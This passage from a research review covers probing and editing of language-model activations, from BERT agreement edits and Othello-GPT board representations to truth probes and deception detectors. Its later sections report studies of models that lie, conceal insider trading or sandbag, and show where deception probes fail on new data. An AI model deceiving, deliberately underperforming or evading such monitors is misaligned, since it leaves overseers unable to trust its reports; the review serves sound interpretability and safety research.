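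*Selectivity* measures how little the validation probe's output changes for the other property, where 1 means no change. (It is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang compute from control tasks.) The overall score is *reliability*, the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S) of completeness C and selectivity S, which is low if either is low.

Canby and colleagues found that stronger edits were more complete but less selective. At BERT's last layer, INLP at its best setting had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures. Methods that adjust the activation until a non-linear probe's prediction changes were nearly as complete as AlterRep but much less selective, and the best of them had a reliability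 of 0.55. However, these non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable only in the last three.

More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Without edits, BERT preferred the correct form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number. But at the last layer, the subject's number is also the number of the verb that BERT is about to output, so an edit there comes close to changing the answer directly, and we learn little from it about how earlier layers work out the agreement.

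The low completeness scores for removal are also open to interpretation. The validation probes were not trained on activations without grammatical number, so their output on one may mean little. Canby and colleagues attribute the low scores to this problem with removal itself, not to a fault in INLP. Changing a property's value has a clearer meaning, because an activation edited from singular to plural can be compared with one from a sentence about "the boys". Experiments on an Othello-playing model, described in the next section, also change a property's value instead of removing the property.

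### Tracing the features behind a probe

Even a reliable edit does not explain how a network computes a label. Palit, Draye and colleagues traced the features that feed a probe in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026). They trained difference-of-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. The reasoning probe distinguished questions that need several steps from questions that need a single fact. They studied each probe at the layer where its score rose most steeply.

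Their method first replaces the MLP in each layer, the part that processes every token separately, with a *transcoder*. This is a network that approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few active features. The method then holds the attention pattern and the other non-linear steps fixed at their values for the prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths gives the influence of any feature on a later quantity. Earlier studies calculated the influence on the next token's score, whereas Palit and colleagues use the probe's score, w·h. They keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect.

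Palit and colleagues traced both targets for the same prompts and compared the two sets of features. For toxicity in Llama, about 244 features fed only the probe, 203 fed only the next token and 169 fed both. They describe the two sets as largely non-overlapping, but by these counts about 40% of the probe's features also fed the next token. For reasoning, the share was 64%.

They then switched off each group of features in turn. The table gives the resulting probe scores in Llama and, in brackets, the share of prompts for which the most likely next token changed.

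| Concept | Probe accuracy | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Sentiment | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Reasoning | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Truthfulness | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

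Toxicity shows the separation most clearly. Switching off the probe-only features pushed its score below zero and never changed the next token, while switching off the output-only features changed every next token and did not affect the score. The other concepts fit less well. The sentiment score overshot zero and reached five times its original size. For reasoning, the shared features mattered more to the probe than the probe-only ones, and removing them changed the next token in 58% of cases. The truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing and had only about 11 probe-only features.

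In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and again changed no next tokens. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed 25% of next tokens. Removing the features that truthfulness shared with the output lowered its score to 2.9 and changed 67% of next tokens. The truthfulness score therefore depends heavily on features that also drive the output.

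Some of the separation follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the groups. The output-only features have a large calculated influence on the next token and little on the probe, so removing hundreds of them should change the token and leave the probe's score largely unchanged. The ablations show that the calculated influences predict the effects of edits fairly well. However, Palit and colleagues report no comparison with removing equal numbers of random features, a control that greatly changed the interpretation of amnesic probing.

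The tracing is more informative about what the probes respond to. In Gemma, most of the toxicity signal came from two first-layer features, one active on insults about a person's intelligence and the other on swear words and slurs. The probe's training data paired toxic sentences with politer versions on the same topic, so recognising rude words may have been enough to tell them apart. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responded to place names and another to claims in the style of news reports. The feature that best predicted the sentiment score was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. These findings come from regressions over 100 prompts per concept. They suggest what each probe detects but don't show that any single feature is necessary.

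Such a result does not yet establish a mechanism. The method holds attention fixed, so it does not explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. The traced graph omits any computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The tracing also stops at the probe, so it leaves out the later steps that turn the label into behaviour. The next token is a narrow test of behaviour, since information about toxicity might affect a refusal several words later. A stricter test would be to predict, for new prompts, how much a given change to one feature will alter both the probe's score and the text that follows.

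## The board state in Othello-GPT, tested several ways

Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers have used almost all of these tests to check the claim that it keeps track of the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times and which the list of moves does not include.

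### The first probes and edits

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one per playable square, so the input did not show that the squares form a grid. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

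For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on the untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time after the seventh layer, but at least 25.4% of the time on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

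They then tested whether the model uses this information. They picked a square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the non-linear probe classified the square as the other colour. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers still draw on unedited activations from earlier in the game. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most likely moves, counting as errors each legal move missing from the model's list and each illegal move in it. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised statistics about which moves follow which are unlikely to produce the right moves for such boards.

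### A different label for the same squares

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but changed the disc labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "theirs" for the opponent's. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With the old labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and non-linear ones 98.7%.

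Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the activations store m and t along separate directions, a linear probe cannot compute their product, as in the earlier example with a and b. It can still find the empty squares, which made up about 53% of all squares in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that found them all and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to the linear probes' accuracy. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, so its success does not show that the model stores colour in a non-linear form.

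The new directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "theirs" direction for one square to the activation at every layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from adjusting activations with the non-linear probe. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Some of the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, attend only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's, as we would expect if the model works with ownership.

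Two comparisons show how much of the probe's accuracy is possible from the list of moves alone. Garg trained a predictor on who had played on each square and how long ago, without working out which discs had changed colour. With discs labelled black and white, it was 80% accurate, compared with 74.5% for a linear probe on the activations. With discs labelled "mine" and "theirs", the predictor reached 81% and the linear probe 98.6%, so the information about discs that changed colour must be much easier to read from the activations than from the list of moves. Garg notes that a predictor with rough rules for colour changes would do better. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) found that a linear probe on the full record of moves avoided 79% of the errors made by always guessing a square's most common state, compared with 97.5% for the same kind of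 probe on the activations of a newly trained model.

A linear probe may fail because of the label chosen for it. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed even though the model stored a closely related property linearly. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a neuron that computes the square of a distance. A researcher would call this representation linear when probing for squared distance but non-linear when probing for distance. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only about the label it was trained on. A large gap between linear and non-linear probes that appears only after the model is trained, as in Li and colleagues' results, is a good reason to try other labels.

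### Many local rules

Successful edits do not explain how the model works out who owns each disc. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, but Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons proposed that the model adds up many separate rules, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-layer neuron that follows one such rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often correct, because the disc on A4 may have trapped those on B4 and C4. But A4 may have been legal because of discs in another direction, and then B4 may still be "mine". Other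 parts of the model have to correct such mistakes.

Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. They trained small decision trees, at most four levels deep, to predict every neuron's activity from the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. To test whether these neurons affect the model's predictions, they selected those that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move on H3 legal, and switched them off. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern did.

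The rules are therefore part of the mechanism, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the relevant positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without such rules.

The model may not always use the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked in this part of the game, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model probably combines more than one method.

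### Tests of coherence

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a consistent representation of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares deep. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal more than 99% of the time.

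Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. If two openings lead to the same board, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the boards differ, it should distinguish continuations that are legal on only one of them. Li and colleagues' main model did well on both tests. Their second model, trained on championship games, did badly, treating most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if the boards were different. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, the main model still produced almost perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately.

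Non-linear probes had decoded the board from the championship model with an error rate as low as 9.4%, so a model can contain a largely decodable board without treating it consistently. The cause is less clear, because the championship games were played strategically and were also far fewer, at about 140,000 compared with 20 million random games.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examines what Othello models learn from further training on a new task. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the models to predict the labels from a small number of games. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games with the same board. The transformer did so 70% of the time, no more often than a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. The models tended to group together boards that had the same legal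 moves. When trained to output the board itself, they often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues think this supports the view that the models rely on heuristics. But further training changes the weights, so the experiment does not contradict the evidence from edits, which concerns what a fixed network uses.

### Where the dispute stands

Studies of other models have confirmed the main findings. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that linear probes work even on a one-layer Othello model. Yuan and Søgaard tested seven families of language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and found evidence that these models learn the board.

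In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games with different rules. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes, which suggests that both games share one representation. The directions for different squares are also related. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) rebuilt the linear probes from one set of vectors for squares, another for ownership and a matrix that combines them. This is evidence that the model stores the board in an orderly way, but the model could still compute the board with many local rules.

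Brodjian and colleagues tested when edits work by training identical networks on four versions of the game. Their edit score runs from −1, when the predicted moves still fit the original board, to 1, when they fit the edited one. The "inverse map" in the table is a small network trained to produce a whole activation from a board, so it does not depend on the probe's directions.

| Rules | Errors avoided by a linear probe | Edit score, linear probe | Edit score, inverse map |
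|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Discs may go next to any of the player's own | 94.7% | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| The same, and discs never change colour | 98.8% | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, but discs never change colour | 100% | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the standard game, edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed after the sixth. Brodjian and colleagues infer that the model assembles the board halfway through and then computes legal moves from it. In the last version, each square always holds the same colour, so the model need not represent colour separately, and a probe can read the board perfectly even from an untrained network. The failure of edits in the third version is more surprising, because legal moves there do depend on colour. The success of edits in standard Othello therefore cannot be assumed for every board that a probe can decode.

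The newest study, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), found that linear probes on the original model can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move. Cao and colleagues leave edits to later work, so this result shows only that these labels are decodable.

Both sides accept that ownership is linearly decodable in the original model and that editing it changes the predicted moves. The local-rules account depends on the probes, since it describes what a neuron does by the squares it pushes towards "mine" or "theirs". The two sides disagree about whether many local rules make up the whole computation or only part of it, and no one has yet explained the remaining neurons well enough to settle this.

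The argument about "world models" is partly about what the term means. Chawla and colleagues use it for any internal representation from which the state of the world can be reconstructed, and Othello-GPT has one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a stronger sense, in which the representation must be coherent, used by the model and able to support generalisation to new situations. The original Othello-GPT meets the first two conditions in tests so far, but experiments with new tasks are evidence that similar models do not meet the third.

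| Test | Result | Source | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black or white | 20.4% errors; 26.7% untrained | Li and colleagues | Little evidence of linear information about colour |
| Non-linear probe, black or white | 1.7% errors; 25.4% untrained | Li and colleagues | Colour is decodable by a non-linear probe |
| Linear probe, mine or theirs | 99.6% accuracy | Nanda and colleagues | Ownership is linearly decodable |
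| Adding a probed direction | Errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 | Nanda and colleagues | The model uses ownership |
| Prediction without colour changes | 81%; linear probe 98.6% | Garg | The probe reads more than where discs were placed |
| Switching off rule neurons | Large drop in 34% of relevant positions, 8% of others | Singh and colleagues | Local rules are part of the mechanism |
| Different openings, same board | Random-game model passes, championship model fails | Vafa and colleagues | Coherence varies with the training data |
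| Learning new labels for boards | Same answer for the same board 70% of the time | Vafa and colleagues | Similar models do not rely on the board in new tasks |
| Changing the rules of the game | Probes still work, most edits fail | Brodjian and colleagues | A decodable board may not be editable |

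## Probes on new kinds of data: truth, deception and language skill

In Othello, researchers can compute the correct label for any position, even one that no game has reached. For properties such as truth, deception or a learner's command of a language, they have to collect labelled examples, and in any collection the property is correlated with others. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the problem with a failure of image classifiers. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand. It will then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

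Testing on held-out photographs does not reveal the fault, because a random split gives both parts the same mixture, so the held-out cows also stand on grass. If 95% of the animals have their usual background, a classifier that detects only the background scores about 95% on both the training and held-out photographs, and more photographs from the same source won't change this. On photographs where every animal has the other's background, the same classifier is always wrong, while one that recognises the animals is always right. To find out which property a probe detects, a researcher therefore needs test data in which the candidate properties predict different labels.

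### Early probes for truth

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a classifier on five of these topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, but later studies of linear probes reused the data and the question.

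The classifier's accuracy averaged 83% on activations from the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, ranging from 69% for statements about chemical elements to 92% for statements about cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, it reached 71% at the best layer. Asking OPT directly whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54% accuracy.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written, about half of them true. It was 56% to 64% accurate, depending on the layer, partly because it labelled about 70% of the sentences as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a new cut-off, accuracy at the best layer rose to 71%. So the classifier's ranking of sentences carried over to the new data better than its cut-off did.

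### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and then inserted "not" into the test sentences. The table shows accuracy at three of the model's last layers. "Extra training" means the probes were also trained on the original statements about the test topic and on negated statements about the other topic.

| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
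|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, extra training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, extra training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right on roughly 18% of the negated facts, since it would have been right only where it was wrong about the original fact. The probes tested did better than that but mostly worse than guessing. Even after training on the same facts without "not" and on 550 negated statements about companies, they were right on at most 60% of the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that correlates with truth in sentences without "not".

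### Properties that accompany truth

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated training examples would probably produce better probes, but they also raise a conceptual objection. Researchers can only train and test a truth probe on statements that they can label without dispute. Among such statements, the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online, socially acceptable to say and likely to appear in textbooks. A probe for any of these properties could score as well as a probe for truth.

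Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth. For example, they can test a probe on popular misconceptions, which are widely believed and false. But no labelled test can separate truth from what the labellers accept as true. Where the labellers are mistaken, a probe that tracks their beliefs will score higher than one that tracks truth. Nobody can check a truth probe on statements whose truth is unknown, which are the statements people most want to use it for.

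Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that a probe's output measures what a model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's views, but they are the opposite of what he believes. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

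They leave open whether language models have beliefs and regard the question as largely empirical. Tracking what is true may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies.

### Searching for truth without labels

One response to the labelling problem is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, were concerned that models trained to imitate people reproduce human errors, and that models trained for high ratings produce errors that the raters miss. They looked for truth through a logical property instead: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

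L = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. It equals 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5, 0.16 when they are 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, whatever the model's own degree of confidence. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations of the positive and negated statements separately, so that both groups had the same mean, to keep the probe from detecting the word "not".

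The method was often more than 80% accurate, and on average about 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. But it was only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the decoder-only design most current language models use.

When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to their facts and company statements, the probes reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. Accuracy cannot fall below 50%, because the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers count whichever choice scores better. At two of the three layers, the probes gave positive statements an average output of at least 0.96 and negated ones less than 0.04, so they had learned to detect "not". Equal means for the two groups prevent a linear probe from doing this, as the theorem behind LEACE implies, but the probes for which Levinstein and Herrmann report numbers had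 a hidden layer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the problem is general, because features unrelated to knowledge can minimize the loss equally well. For example, if every text mentions whether a character named Alice agrees with the statement, a probe that outputs 1 for the version Alice would accept and 0 for the other has zero loss, even if Alice is always wrong. In their experiments, unsupervised methods (those that use no labels) found whichever feature was most prominent, which was not always knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

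Contrast pairs can still help when researchers add labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Logistic regression on contrast pairs worked best.

### Transfer across topics and negation

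Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to answer these criticisms by experiment. They used "truth" to mean only the factual correctness of simple statements, so their study does not cover a model that obeys an instruction to give a wrong answer. They wrote 1,496 statements about which country a city is in, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words and 3,960 comparing two numbers. They also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They used each country about as often in false statements as in true ones so that its name would not give away the answer.

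Marks and Tegmark then tested whether a truth probe might really detect probable text. In Llama-2-70B, the probability of a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. For the negated versions the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on the Spanish statements but worse than guessing on some of the datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Probability alone therefore cannot explain how well the truth probes did across datasets.

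Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, and a simple model shows why. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they do not. For statements without "not", t and a are always equal, so a probe with the score t + 2a labels them all correctly. For "The city of Beijing is not in China", t is −1 and a is 1, so the score is 1 and the probe wrongly labels the statement as true. It makes the same mistake on every negated statement, which is one way to get results below 50% like those of Levinstein and Herrmann. To label both kinds of statement correctly, a probe trained on both has to give t more weight than a.

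Probes transferred best in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Probes trained only on number comparisons with "larger" and "smaller" classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly with all three fitting methods that Marks and Tegmark used. In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, but in the 70-billion model they separated along the same direction.

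Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They gave a model two Spanish statements marked TRUE or FALSE and a third to judge, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. An effect of 0 means the model's judgement of false statements did not change, and 1 means it became as confident in them as in true ones.

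| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Truth probes based on the difference of means had a larger effect on the models' judgements than those based on logistic regression in every row of the table, although both kinds classified the statements about Spanish with similar accuracy. A direction learned from statements about cities could change a judgement of a statement about Spanish, so the models must use something that the two topics share.

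The last row makes it harder to conclude that the shared feature is truth. When Marks and Tegmark used the difference of means, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text had almost as much effect as the best truth directions. They suggest this may be because truth and probability almost coincide for the Spanish statements. Repeating the edits on the negated Spanish statements, where the two are opposed, would better test whether the directions change truth or probability.

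### What the truth experiments leave open

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements do not let them distinguish truth from common belief or verifiability. With their experiments, they answer the objection about negation and show that text probability is not the whole explanation, but they do not answer Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection.

Research on how a truth direction arises may narrow the possibilities for what it represents. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model benefits from representing a statement as false because the text that follows may correct it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a one-layer transformer that develops such a direction when true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Separating the two helps the model predict what comes next.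 However, a direction for "the kind of claim found in reliable sources" would help just as much, and that property differs from truth wherever the sources are wrong.

### Deception probes on new data

A reliable truth probe would still miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead in this way. Other researchers train probes on deception directly, but these probes too may detect features that accompany deception rather than deception itself.

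Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They fitted five probes per behaviour, using logistic regression or the difference of means and several ways of combining tokens. The table gives the best AUROC on each dataset.

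| Behaviour | Familiar data | AUROC | New data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Facts, with instructions to be honest or deceptive | 1.000 | AI Liar: same answer, different instructions | 0.992 |
| Deception | As above | 1.000 | Roleplaying: same instructions, different answers | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Artificial single messages | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Claims about cities, translations and other facts | 0.976 | Claims about arithmetic | 0.879 |

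The two deception tests, AI Liar and Roleplaying, differ in how well they separate lying from a motive to lie. In the training data, the model is told that it is an honest or a deceptive assistant and then begins the same true sentence. AI Liar also puts the same statement in an honest and a deceptive context. In one example, a sales assistant tells a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. Only the deceptive version offers the assistant a reward for selling the shirt, so a probe could score well by detecting the motive. Both versions of a Roleplaying example contain the same motive and differ only in whether the character gives in to it. The best AUROC on Roleplaying fell to 0.706.

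The sycophancy probes may also be using a shortcut, which is to detect whether a reply repeats the user's claim. Every sycophantic reply does, but so do 29% of the training examples labelled as not sycophantic, because the user was right. A probe that detected only repetition would have an AUROC of about 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The score of 0.976 on familiar data is well above this, but the 0.879 on arithmetic is only slightly better if a similar share of users are right in those examples. Bajwa and Poesio list this untested shortcut as a limitation.

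Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason why their scores on new data are lower than those of earlier studies. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For high-stakes situations, size probably explains little of the gap. Bajwa and Poesio's attention-based probe scored 0.755 on the real conversations, compared with about 0.96 in a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues that used a 70-billion-parameter model. But in that study's comparison of model sizes, the same probe scored 0.887 with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 with 70 billion.

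Adding the directions to a model's activations can change how it classifies a conversation without much effect on how it behaves in one. Bajwa and Poesio asked the model whether a conversation showed the behaviour and, separately, had another language model rate new replies written under the edit. On the real conversations, adding twice the difference of means for high stakes changed the model's answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between low- and high-stakes cases. The rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale, and the text became less coherent. For deception on the new datasets, the ratings also changed little.

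### Choosing which directions a probe may use

A probe may perform worse on new data because the activations lack the relevant information or because the probe has learned to use the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separate these two explanations. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the Roleplaying dataset and tested them on three others. In two of these, Report and Confirm, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information. In Report, it decides whether to disclose this, and in Confirm, it is asked to confirm that it did not use insider information. In the third, Sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on certain tasks.

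The ordinary probe's AUROC was 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then described each activation by its position along the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these components reached an AUROC of at least 0.869 on all three. The components therefore contained the information needed to classify the new data, so the Roleplaying probe must have combined them in a way that did not suit that data.

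To see how much better the probe could do, they let a search procedure choose the components one at a time using labelled examples from the new dataset, while still fitting the weights on Roleplaying. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report with about 15 components and to 0.832 on Sandbagging with about 14. These scores show what is possible with labels from the new setting. Choosing the components with the most variance did not work nearly as well on these two datasets, and choosing those the original probe weighted most was no better than using the full activations.

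Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without any data from the new setting. They showed a language model the Roleplaying examples at the two ends of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful the contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One component given the top rating contrasted denying and deflecting with giving details, while a low-rated one contrasted medical leave with reports on projects. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap to the search procedure, but only 0.662 on Sandbagging, closing 25% of the gap.

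These results suggest that some of what a deception probe learns is specific to its training stories and that removing this part can help. They are weaker evidence for a general deception direction. The search chose five components for more than one dataset and none for all three. Even the useful components seem to correspond to ways of talking, such as denial and hedging, that honest people also use. The study covers one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not edit the components to test whether the model uses them.

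Another difficulty is that most of these datasets rely on prompts that ask or tempt a model to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared such prompted lies with lies trained into a model. To study the trained lies, Cooney taught 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified the beliefs using the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. According to the LessWrong post on the paper, most earlier models trained this way did not meet that standard.

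Two activation probes and two other detectors got better at detecting prompted lies as model capability increased, across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Both probes did much worse on the 13 trained models. The only detector that remained strong was a language model that read the written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Their usefulness as monitors is a separate question, which the next section discusses.

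### Language proficiency

Accompanying features can also make a probe's results misleading when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knows a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, labelled on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native writers. The activations came from seven models, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. Three of their five probe types were linear and two had a hidden layer.

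They measured agreement with the official levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For comparison, they trained a predictor on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Test essays | Average over all probes | Text lengths only | Difference |
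|---|---|---|---|
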